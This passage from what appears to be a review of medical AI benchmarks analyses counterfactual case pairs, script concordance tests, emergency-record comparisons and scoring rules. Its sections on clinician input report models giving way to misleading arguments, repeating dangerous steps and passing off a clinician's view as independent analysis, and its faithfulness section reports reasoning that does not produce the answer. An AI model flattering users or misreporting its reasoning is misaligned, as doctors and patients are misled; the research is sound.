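| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 82.0% | 60.8% | 21.2 | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, EA-RAG | 81.6% | 65.0% | 16.6 | 20.3% |

Adewuyi and colleagues give the gap between base and robust accuracy as 16 to 28 percentage points, but by their own scores it is nearly 31 for GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had almost the same base accuracy, yet GPT-5.4 solved both cases in a pair about 11 to 12 percentage points more often than the other two. A test with only single cases like the originals would have ranked the three about equal. The newer models do better here than the 2025 models do on MedEinst, even under the same rule for counting traps, but the cases differ so much that the comparison is little evidence of progress.

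The pairs also expose a weakness in ordinary retrieval, which ranks passages by how closely they match the whole question. The two cases in a pair share almost all their words, and their similarity score was about 0.94 out of 1, so the search returns nearly the same passages for both. As a result, the finding that should change the diagnosis hardly affects what the model reads.

Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that ordinary retrieval gives no benefit on the changed cases. However, they base this on a comparison with Kimi K2.5, a different model, and did not test GPT-4o without retrieval. Their other results suggest that more passages can do harm, since GPT-4o's robust accuracy fell from 46.5% to 43.3% when it received five passages instead of two.

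*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* tests more of the newer models. It has 89 linked pairs of cases in which a change, such as in kidney function or pregnancy status, alters whether a safety rule applies. Experts checked every question. On average, the 28 models solved both cases in 20.0% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored highest at 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 38.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.3%. Models had to select exactly the right set of drugs, which is a stricter standard than naming one diagnosis.

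Most models were better at raising a warning than at withdrawing one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62.0% of the questions right when the change made a drug unsafe, but only 35.3% when the change removed the danger. Models often mentioned the changed detail in their explanation and then kept the old warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well in both directions (74.6% and 77.9%). An unnecessary warning can also cause harm, because the patient may go without a useful drug.

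### Asking the model to write the change

Researchers can ask the model to write the second case. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 MedQA questions each. After a model had answered a question, they chose a different answer option as the target and asked for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then rewrote the question and answered the new version. An attempt was valid if the new answer matched the target and the change was plausible and small.

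In one valid attempt, the question asked for the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a man weighing 50 kg. The drug spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5, or 1,500 units. The target answer was 3,000 units, and MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, reached it by changing the man's weight to 100 kg.

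The models made valid changes in only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%). In 57.3% of the failures, the change left the answer the same. GPT-4o mini, for example, changed a patient with signs of Crohn's disease from a man to a woman. Another 26.0% of the failures changed too much of the case, and 15.5% restated the target answer without altering the clinical facts. MedGemma did best, with valid changes in 63.3% of its attempts and correct answers to 87.1% of the original questions. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but made valid changes in only 10.0% of its attempts.

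The low total is hard to interpret because the target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own, and some targets are much harder to reach than others. In the heparin question, for example, the patient would have had to weigh 1 kg if the target had been 30 units, another of the options. Nobody worked out how many of the 900 targets a careful doctor could have reached with a small change, so the best possible score is unknown.

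The marking was also automatic. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 changes and MedGemma judged the other 63, although both were among the models being tested. No clinician checked whether the target answer was correct for the rewritten case. A model could therefore pass by changing its answer to the target for a bad reason. GPT-4o mini and the medical model OpenBioLLM date from 2024, and none of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026. The test would be more informative with current models, targets chosen by clinicians, and rewritten cases reviewed by a doctor.

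### Changes that should make no difference

A model that changes its diagnosis whenever the text changes would do well on the second case in a pair for the wrong reason, so testers also need edits that should not change the answer. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence giving an age, race and sex before each question, and 20.3% of 5,400 answers differed from the answer without it. Some of the added sentences did not fit the questions. One case introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman, so a changed answer there may only reflect confusion.

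Some answers would also have changed without any edit, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with the wording unchanged, and comparing the runs in pairs. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A 10% change after an edit could therefore be due entirely to the model's ordinary inconsistency.

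Comparing the disagreement rate between different descriptions with the rate between repeat runs is necessary but can still miss a real effect. Suppose an agent prescribes an opioid in 20% of runs for patients with one description and in 30% for patients with another. Two runs with different descriptions will disagree 38% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8). Two runs with the same description will disagree 32% of the time for one group and 42% for the other, an average of 37%. A ten-point difference in treatment adds only one point to the disagreement rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend also testing whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other, as they would with a biased agent. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses the repeat-run baseline and also reports the smallest effect its design could detect.

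The same check would help with trap rates. If a model that had solved an original case missed it 10% of the time when asked again, the changed finding would not account for all of a 20% trap rate. Adewuyi and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the model to choose its most likely words, but one of the models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested still gave inconsistent answers at that setting.

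A model's answer can also change simply because a case is reworded. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains cases with the patient's gender, the writing style or the format altered, along with clinicians' answers to the same cases. *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examined its results on gender and style. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had an effect larger than random variation, but 12 of those effects disappeared when the study compared the edit with a neutral paraphrase that changed about as many words. In those 12 cases, the models were reacting to rewording in general, which is a weakness but not evidence of bias against a particular group.

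It is also hard to check that an edit kept the meaning. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) warns that standard similarity scores can rate two statements as close even when they contradict each other, for example about whether the patient has chest pain. The same weakness makes retrieval return the same passages for both cases in a pair. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) had doctors judge the rewritten cases instead, and kept only those for which their majority verdict had not changed. This removed roughly 10% to 23% of the cases in which the patient's gender had been changed. The models' accuracy still dropped on the remaining cases, so changes in the doctors' verdicts can't explain the whole effect.

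### What the proposed remedies gained

The MedEinst researchers also built a system, ECR-Agent, to deal with the trap. It lists five possible diagnoses and separately records which findings are present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches the medical literature for discriminating findings and checks each diagnosis for expected findings that the case lacks. Before the test, it learned from 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes. Running on Qwen3-32B, it had these results:

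| | Qwen3-32B alone | With ECR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 40.3% | 69.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 11.9% | 24.2% |
| Trap rate, repeats only | 43.5% | 33.8% |
| Trap rate, any miss | 70.5% | 65.2% |

Robust accuracy doubled, but most of the improvement was on the original cases. Among solved originals, the share whose changed case was also solved rose only from 29.5% to 34.8%. Because the system solved many more originals, the share of all pairs in which it repeated the original diagnosis also rose, from 17.5% to 23.5%. The training cases came from the same simulation as the test, so the system may have learned how the simulation assigns diseases, in addition to learning medicine. The other 17 systems had no such training. Without the training stage, ECR-Agent reached a robust accuracy of 19.9%, which is a fairer measure of what the reasoning steps contribute.

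The published example also raises doubts about ECR-Agent's reasoning. ECR-Agent chose the expected answer, pulmonary embolism, for the smoker with the past clot. But it wrongly treated the clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. It also counted the lack of imaging against a collapsed lung but not against pulmonary embolism, although doctors normally confirm both with a scan.

EA-RAG, the method from MamaBench, extracts the findings from a case and checks whether the retrieved passages cover each one. For any finding not covered, it runs extra searches on how that finding changes the patient's care. It also gives the model instructions, such as to diagnose from the case before consulting the passages. Robust accuracy rose from 46.5% to 49.3% for GPT-4o and from 60.8% to 65.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a test of 217 pairs, those are net gains of about six and nine pairs.

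Adewuyi and colleagues take this as confirmation that retrieval quality is the main obstacle, but in their breakdown for GPT-4o, the instructions helped at least as much as the extra searches. Compared with retrieving five passages alone, adding the instructions solved seven more pairs, and the extra searches then solved another six. Checking coverage without running new searches added none. The instructions came from an analysis of 113 earlier failures, probably on the same pairs, so the gain may be smaller on new cases.

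*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that edits a case's findings during diagnosis. Several copies of a model play specialists who discuss the case. Each removes, reverses or replaces a finding and measures how much the model's confidence in a diagnosis falls. A large drop suggests that the diagnosis depends on that finding. In one case, a model playing a lung specialist first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome in a man with a brain bleed. After the discussion, it switched to the correct diagnosis, fluid in the lungs caused by the brain injury.

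The method raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on three sets of single cases by 13.2 points, compared with asking it to reason step by step. The gain for m1, a small medical model, was 2.2 points. Without the editing step, Llama's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of only six diagnoses, because that comparison used 30 cases. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which many commercial models do not provide. You and colleagues did not test it on counterfactual pairs, so it is not known whether a system that edits findings while it reasons is better at detecting a finding that someone else has changed.

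## Judging the steps before the final diagnosis

Researchers score paired cases by the model's final diagnosis, but doctors do much of their reasoning earlier, as they list the conditions that could explain the symptoms, choose tests to tell them apart, and revise how likely each one is as results arrive. A model can mishandle several of these steps and still name the right disease once a decisive test result is in. By then, a real patient might have had a needless scan or gone hours without urgent treatment.

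### Twenty-nine cases and an all-or-nothing rule

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first reads the patient's story and selects the plausible diagnoses from a list. It then answers questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, with its earlier answers still in view. Medical students marked the responses against the manual's answer key.

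Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Yet every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study. These figures suggest that the models can reach the right final diagnosis even when they handle the differential diagnosis poorly.

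Much of the contrast comes from the definition of failure. A model failed a question unless it selected every correct option and no incorrect one, so it had far more chances to make a mistake on a differential question than on a question with a single right answer. For example, if a differential question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%.

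Rao and colleagues also report a regression on accuracy. Compared with questions about tests, accuracy was 13 points higher on final diagnoses and 8 points lower on differentials, a gap of 21 points. This measure must give partial credit, because adding 21 points to a success rate below 20% on differentials would put final diagnoses at about 40%, not 90%. The models were weaker on the differential, but by much less than the failure rates suggest.

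Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, because the model answers the differential question before it has seen the test results. No clinicians took the test, so nobody knows how often a good doctor would reproduce the manual's list exactly. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. That may be true, but a list with one disease too many and a list with one too few count equally as failures, and only the short list would suggest settling early.

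Optional reasoning settings were also turned off, so the scores for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (both 2025) probably understate their ability. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* found the same pattern in 2023. On 36 cases from the same manual, ChatGPT scored 76.9% on final diagnoses and did worst on the initial differential diagnosis.

To summarise performance in one number, Rao and colleagues created the PrIME-LLM score. They plot a model's accuracy on the five types of question (differential, tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous) along five spokes of a wheel, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies, in order around the wheel, are a, b, c, d and e, the score works out to:

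(ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

Multiplying the accuracies turns a 10-point difference into 17 points, because a model that is 90% accurate on every type of question scores 0.81 and one that is 80% accurate scores 0.64. This explains much of why PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) to 0.78 for Grok 4 (2025), while overall accuracy stayed between 81% and 90%. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The score also depends on the order of the spokes. A model with perfect accuracy on three types of question and 50% on the other two scores 0.65 if the two weak types are next to each other and 0.60 if they are not.

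### How far one finding should move a diagnosis

Medical schools have long used script concordance testing, a format that tests a single step of reasoning. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes it, the test-taker reads a short case with a hypothesis, learns one new fact, and rates how that fact affects the hypothesis. The scorer then compares the rating with those of an expert panel.

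The 22-year-old smoker from MedEinst can serve as an example. He has sudden chest pain, and the hypothesis is pulmonary embolism. The new fact is that he once had a clot in a deep vein. The test-taker chooses a rating from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), where 0 means that the fact changes nothing. In the usual scoring method, the credit for a rating is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular rating. With an invented panel of ten doctors, the credits would be:

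| Rating | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

A model that answers +2 gets half a point, since its answer is in the right direction but further than most of the panel went. The panel's members would average only 0.77 on this item, so a model's score should be compared with doctors' scores, not with 100%.

Suppose the new fact is that the smoker has hay fever. Nearly all the experts would answer 0. A model that answers +1 based on some link between allergies and clotting would get little or no credit, however fluent its explanation.

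Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues used this format to build concor.dance, a benchmark of 750 questions from ten medical datasets. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. These are the scores for five of the ten models, from PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, which summarises the 2025 journal article:

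| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 63.9% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (2025) | 52.1% |

An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also reports 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. The models matched or beat the students on several component exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

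Models trained to reason at length chose the strongest ratings too often and failed to identify when a new fact should change nothing. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. According to ICT&health (2025), they gave justifications for such details instead of dismissing them. This may be because ordinary exam questions seldom include irrelevant facts, so a model trained on many of them may treat every detail as relevant.

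PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly fit this idea. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but o3, which is one, scored highest. It is also unclear how much of the difference in scores comes from the rating scale. "Much more likely" has no fixed numerical meaning, so a model and a doctor could agree that a past clot triples the odds of an embolism and still choose different ratings. Answering +2 where the panel answers 0 is a more serious mistake than answering +2 where it answers +1, and an average score does not show how many errors were of each kind.

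### Successive findings in real emergency cases

Each concor.dance question tests a single hypothesis. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extends the format to several competing diagnoses and a sequence of findings. An emergency physician wrote each of the 194 cases from a real patient's notes, with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives a new finding, such as a laboratory result, rates its effect on a diagnosis from −2 to +2, and ranks all the diagnoses. Two other physicians rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements.

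Mehandru and colleagues compared ratings using a weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement is the distance between the two ratings divided by 4. If the physicians chose +2, the penalty is 0.25 for answering +1 and 1 for answering −2. The eight models scored between 0.54 (Phi-4, a small Microsoft model) and 0.69 (o4-mini, 2025), which indicates moderate to substantial agreement. GPT-5.2 (late 2025) scored 0.68.

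The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, but their final rankings of the candidate diagnoses agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77. GPT-5.2's final rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' consensus, which is lower than the correlation between the two physicians, even though the consensus came partly from their own ratings.

Mehandru and colleagues also tested two conditions. In one, the model saw all the findings at once and picked a diagnosis, as in an ordinary exam. In the other, it received the findings in sequence, along with the physicians' written explanations of every step so far. The table shows how often the model chose the correct diagnosis.

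| Model | All findings at once | Findings in sequence | In sequence, with physicians' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 61.9% | 70.1% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 68.0% | 79.9% |
| o4-mini | 58.8% | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 62.4% | 64.2% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.3% | 63.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.2% | 62.4% | 81.4% |
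| Phi-4 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 77.3% |

Accuracy fell as a case went on, and Mehandru and colleagues suggest that early misjudgements carried over into later steps. But seven of the eight models did better when given the findings in sequence than when given them all at once. With 194 cases, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so most of these differences are uncertain on their own. Still, they don't suggest that working step by step hurts the final diagnosis.

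Mehandru and colleagues think the large gains from the physicians' explanations suggest that models struggle more with structuring their reasoning than with medical knowledge. However, the explanations supply both structure and knowledge. In one, the physician notes that pulmonary embolism does not typically cause abdominal tenderness and concludes that it is the least likely diagnosis. This gives the model both a medical fact and the disease's rank. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may help partly by pointing the model to the most relevant diagnosis.

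In their sample case, GPT-5.2 Thinking chose the correct diagnosis after four steps, but its reasoning along the way was wrong. A test that marked only the final answer would have given it full credit.

ER-Reason also shows that some models overreact to new facts more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking gave 737 nonzero ratings, while GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 323. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 rated findings about as well as the ordinary version, whereas several reasoning models did badly on concor.dance. Claude's reasoning version was slightly worse than its ordinary version at keeping the candidates in the right order.

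Scores were much lower when models had to name the diagnosis from the patient's notes without a list of candidates. The best model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, gave the exact billing code in 39.9% of cases and the right broad category in 45.1%. Matching the exact code is a strict standard because two doctors who agree about a patient may still choose different codes, but this is a weaker excuse for getting the category wrong.

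### When a doctor's opinion comes first

A doctor who consults an assistant often already has a theory. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how such a theory affects the model's answer. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed accounts of difficult real cases, and 21 versions of eight models with different reasoning settings.

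Each model first gave its own differential and next steps. In a separate condition, it also received a clinician's reasoning, either sound or misleading, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The sound reasoning listed the correct diagnosis among others and gave sensible next steps. The misleading reasoning left out the correct diagnosis and suggested steps an inexperienced doctor might plausibly choose. Lopez and colleagues ran each combination 20 times.

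After seeing the sound reasoning, the models agreed with the clinician much more often. The share of runs in which a model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the same measure for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with gains for all 21 versions. After misleading reasoning, that share fell by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 versions.

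The gain from good advice is not comparable with the loss from bad advice, although it looks much larger. The clinician's sound list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it. When the advice was misleading, a model only had to keep the diagnosis it would have listed anyway, but the weaker models often failed to do so, and GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. It is also reasonable for a model to move somewhat towards a colleague's view, because doctors rightly give weight to one another's opinions.

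Clinicians also classified the misleading next steps by the harm they could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) at its high reasoning setting. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 27 such steps, so these figures are rough. Counting only steps that a model repeated in more than half its runs cut the average rate across models from 32.1% to 5.3%, and kept 73.1% of the helpful steps in a matching test.

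A simpler safeguard is to begin the clinician's message with a statement of low confidence in the reasoning. With this statement, GPT-5 without extra reasoning recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading advice and kept the benefit of sound advice. Doctors who are wrong without knowing it need this protection most but are unlikely to add the statement themselves, so a hospital would probably have to add it to every request. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

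In a second experiment, the clinician argued with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis, defending the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and a plausible wrong one if it was right. Lopez and colleagues included only runs in which the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list. The table combines these results with the losses from the first experiment.

| Model | Loss after misleading reasoning (points) | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Gave up the correct diagnosis |
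|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 1.7 to 4.4 | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama agreed with almost any argument, so a doctor could not treat their agreement as evidence of being right. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted wrong arguments but also rejected about three out of four correct ones. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion might prefer this, but it would be a serious drawback for a doctor who has examined the patient and noticed something the model missed.

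Whether the clinician gave reasons also affected how often the models abandoned a correct diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning did so in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis, and in 16.5% when the clinician simply asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving way to 73.9% of bare assertions and 42.9% of reasoned arguments. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat an unexplained statement as an authoritative judgement but examine explicit reasons more critically, though their experiments could not test this.

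### Raw emergency records and a comparison with doctors

Unlike these studies, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) gave doctors and a model the same unedited records, from 76 patients in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team, led by researchers there and at Harvard, compared OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) with two attending physicians in internal medicine at three points: triage, evaluation by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

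*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The researchers chose patients at random from a two-week period and copied the text at each point directly from the record. At triage, this included the nurse's note, vital signs and main complaint. Two other attending physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and decided on the true diagnosis. They later graded the lists of up to five diagnoses without knowing who or what had written them. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close.

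| | Triage | Emergency physician's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It got nine more patients right than the better physician there, but only two more at admission, where the overall differences were not statistically significant. The graders could rarely guess the source of a list, but they independently gave the same grade only 54% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

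This result is strong evidence against the view that language models do badly as soon as the information is incomplete or untidy. It seems to contradict Rao and colleagues, but the two tests have almost opposite scoring rules. In the emergency test, a five-item list earns credit if any entry is good, while in the MSD Manual test, one wrong or missing entry makes the whole list a failure. A model or a doctor could easily do well under the first rule and badly under the second.

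The records also contained the triage nurse's presumptive diagnosis and, in later notes, the treating doctors' assessments. Lopez and colleagues' results suggest that a model will tend to adopt such opinions, which helps when they are right. The comparison was fair because the two physicians read the same text, but some of the accuracy at later stages probably came from the doctors who had written the notes.

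Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors mainly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient, but the test covered none of these decisions. All 76 patients had been admitted, so the test did not cover people an emergency department sends home. The comparison used text alone, whereas a doctor in the room can see how ill someone looks. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objecting to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions.

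In another of the team's experiments, a useful counterpart to script concordance testing, models estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases. The team compared the estimates with reference values based on the medical literature. The o1-preview model did about as well as GPT-4, or modestly better. Estimates from the 553 clinicians who had answered the same questions varied far more than either model's. On the cardiac ischaemia case, o1-preview was much closer than the clinicians to the reference value after the test.

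Five cases are too few for a general conclusion. However, a model loses marks on concordance when it disagrees with a panel of doctors, and doctors as a group may not be good at estimating how much a test result should change a probability. The model could therefore sometimes be right when it disagrees with the panel.

### Grading the written reasoning

Researchers can also ask a model to write out its reasoning, then grade what it writes. Brodeur and colleagues did this with a ten-point scale for clinical documentation on 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages. The o1-preview model earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. On the same cases, though, o1-preview was not significantly better than the doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a clinician must not miss. The scale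 rewards clear and complete explanation, which models are very good at, while busy doctors often don't write down all their reasoning.

MedR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, grades individual reasoning steps. Its 1,453 cases come from published case reports, which also supply the reference reasoning. An automated evaluator based on a language model splits each response into steps and computes three scores. Efficiency is the share of steps that add something new. Factuality is the share of those steps that are medically correct. Completeness is the share of the reference's steps that appear in the response. Factuality and completeness are similar to fact precision and fact recall.

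Suppose the reference explanation for the invented patient's high potassium has five steps: her potassium rose from 4.4 to 5.7, she started lisinopril, lisinopril can raise potassium, the heart clinic added spironolactone, and spironolactone can raise potassium too. A model gives the first three and then repeats the first in other words. Its efficiency is 3/4, its factuality is 3/3 and its completeness is 3/5. Every statement in the answer is true, but it omits spironolactone, so a doctor who relied on it could leave her on the drug.

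The five reasoning models in the original test, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored above 90% on factuality but often left out important steps. They diagnosed more than 85% of cases correctly when they had enough test results, and did worse when they had to recommend tests or plan treatment. A low completeness score does not always mean the reasoning was poor. The doctors who wrote the case reports already knew the answer, and a model that reached it by a different sound route would lose marks. The evaluator is also a model and can make mistakes.

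None of these grades shows whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A model may reach a diagnosis for one reason and write down another, in which case a doctor who checks the explanation would not be checking the actual reason for the diagnosis. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it determines the answer. *RFEval* (2026) tests this by altering the reasoning in a model's output and letting the model continue. Reasoning counts as faithful only if it supports the same position as the answer and changing it affects the answer.

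About half of the outputs from 12 open models failed this test, most often because the reasoning and the answer supported different positions. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its faithfulness. The test covered general tasks such as mathematics and coding, so the results are only indirect evidence about medical assistants.

ER-Reason includes a weaker check on medical reasoning, which measures whether a model that rates a diagnosis as more likely also moves that diagnosis up its ranking. GPT-5.2 was consistent in all 354 of its nonzero ratings, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking was consistent in 87.4% of its 737. This consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it, because a model could choose the ranking first and write ratings to match.

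Lopez and colleagues found a related problem that is harder for a reader to spot than the mismatches between explanation and answer in the medication-safety pairs. Their models were told to analyse each case independently, but they presented the clinician's diagnoses and next steps as part of their own analysis. A doctor reading such an answer could easily mistake a colleague's repeated opinion for a second opinion.

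## Why accuracy falls when a question needs inference

Several faults can produce the same wrong answer, and most published scores combine them. Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor way to find out what went wrong, because that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. It is more reliable to change one thing about the test, such as which records the model receives, and see whether accuracy changes.

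### Five explanations for a lost mark

Suppose an assistant gets no credit for explaining the invented patient's high potassium. The table gives five possible reasons and a test for each.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence never reached the model | The search missed the heart clinic's note about spironolactone | Put the note in front of the model and ask again |
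| The model had the evidence but did not select it | The note was one of forty, and the model passed over it | Remove the irrelevant notes and ask again |
| A step of inference failed | The model listed both drugs but did not connect spironolactone with potassium | Ask about each step separately, then ask the whole question |
| A common pattern overrode the patient's finding | The model gave a familiar explanation without weighing the second drug | Change that one finding and see whether the answer changes |
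| The scoring penalised a longer answer | The model named both drugs but left out a start date that the reference included | Mark the same answer again, fact by fact |

Paired cases, and the trap rate calculated from them, address the overriding pattern, but the other explanations are harder to separate. For *a missing passage*, for example, *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes passages that no query could have returned from passages that the model never queried for, but the two look identical afterwards. No assistant will find the spironolactone if the search doesn't cover the heart clinic's notes. If the search does cover them but the assistant stops once it has found lisinopril, a better search engine won't help much.

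When a model fails to find a passage, researchers can test whether the cause was its queries or the search engine by keeping the engine and the records fixed and changing only how the model searches. If the passage then turns up, the engine could have found it with a different query. This works for a single question, but a fall in the total number of failures is harder to interpret because two systems can fail on different questions.

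The model may also receive the right passage and not use it. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) examined failures hop by hop on three standard sets of non-medical questions. In nearly half of the failed hops, the search had returned the right passage but the model had not extracted the fact from it. None of the search improvements they tried resolved these failures. On real patient records, Cahoon and colleagues found that fact recall was 0.10 to 0.20 lower on multi-hop questions, depending on how the models accessed the notes.

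*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found cases in which models did better on scientific multi-hop questions when they searched in several rounds than when they received the ideal evidence all at once. A low score on a test that supplies the evidence could therefore reflect the difficulty of taking it all in together, which searching in stages partly avoids.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

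Even a small error rate adds up over several steps. If a question needs four steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With ten steps, that falls to about 60%.

If a model gets each of four steps wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers about 81% of questions correctly. This is close to the worst case of 80%, where no two errors fall on the same question. If the errors always fall on the same questions, accuracy stays at 95%. Independence is a strong assumption. Errors probably overlap, since a model that misreads how a hospital writes dates will get every step involving a date wrong.

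The calculation also assumes that a step is as easy inside a chain as it is alone. A model may correctly answer that spironolactone raises potassium when asked directly, but fail to use that fact when it first has to find the drug among forty notes. In that case, the 95% measured on separate questions overestimates the model's accuracy on steps within the chain. Accuracy can also be higher than calculated, because a model can correct an earlier mistake when a later result doesn't fit, or reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question through faulty reasoning.

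Strict marking can produce the same decline even when the questions need no inference. Like the all-or-nothing rule for the MSD Manual cases, it penalises longer answers because they have more facts to leave out, even if fact recall stays the same. A fall in accuracy from short answers to long ones is therefore not enough to show that the model reasons badly.

### What the theory covers

Some researchers suspect that the fall in accuracy has a deeper cause in the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. In each attention layer, every position in the text receives a set of weighted averages of information from other positions.

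Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied how well one such layer can compose two functions, that is, use the output of one as the input to the other. For example, finding the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father requires first finding out who the father was. Similarly, finding out what the drug added by the heart clinic does to potassium requires first finding out which drug it was.

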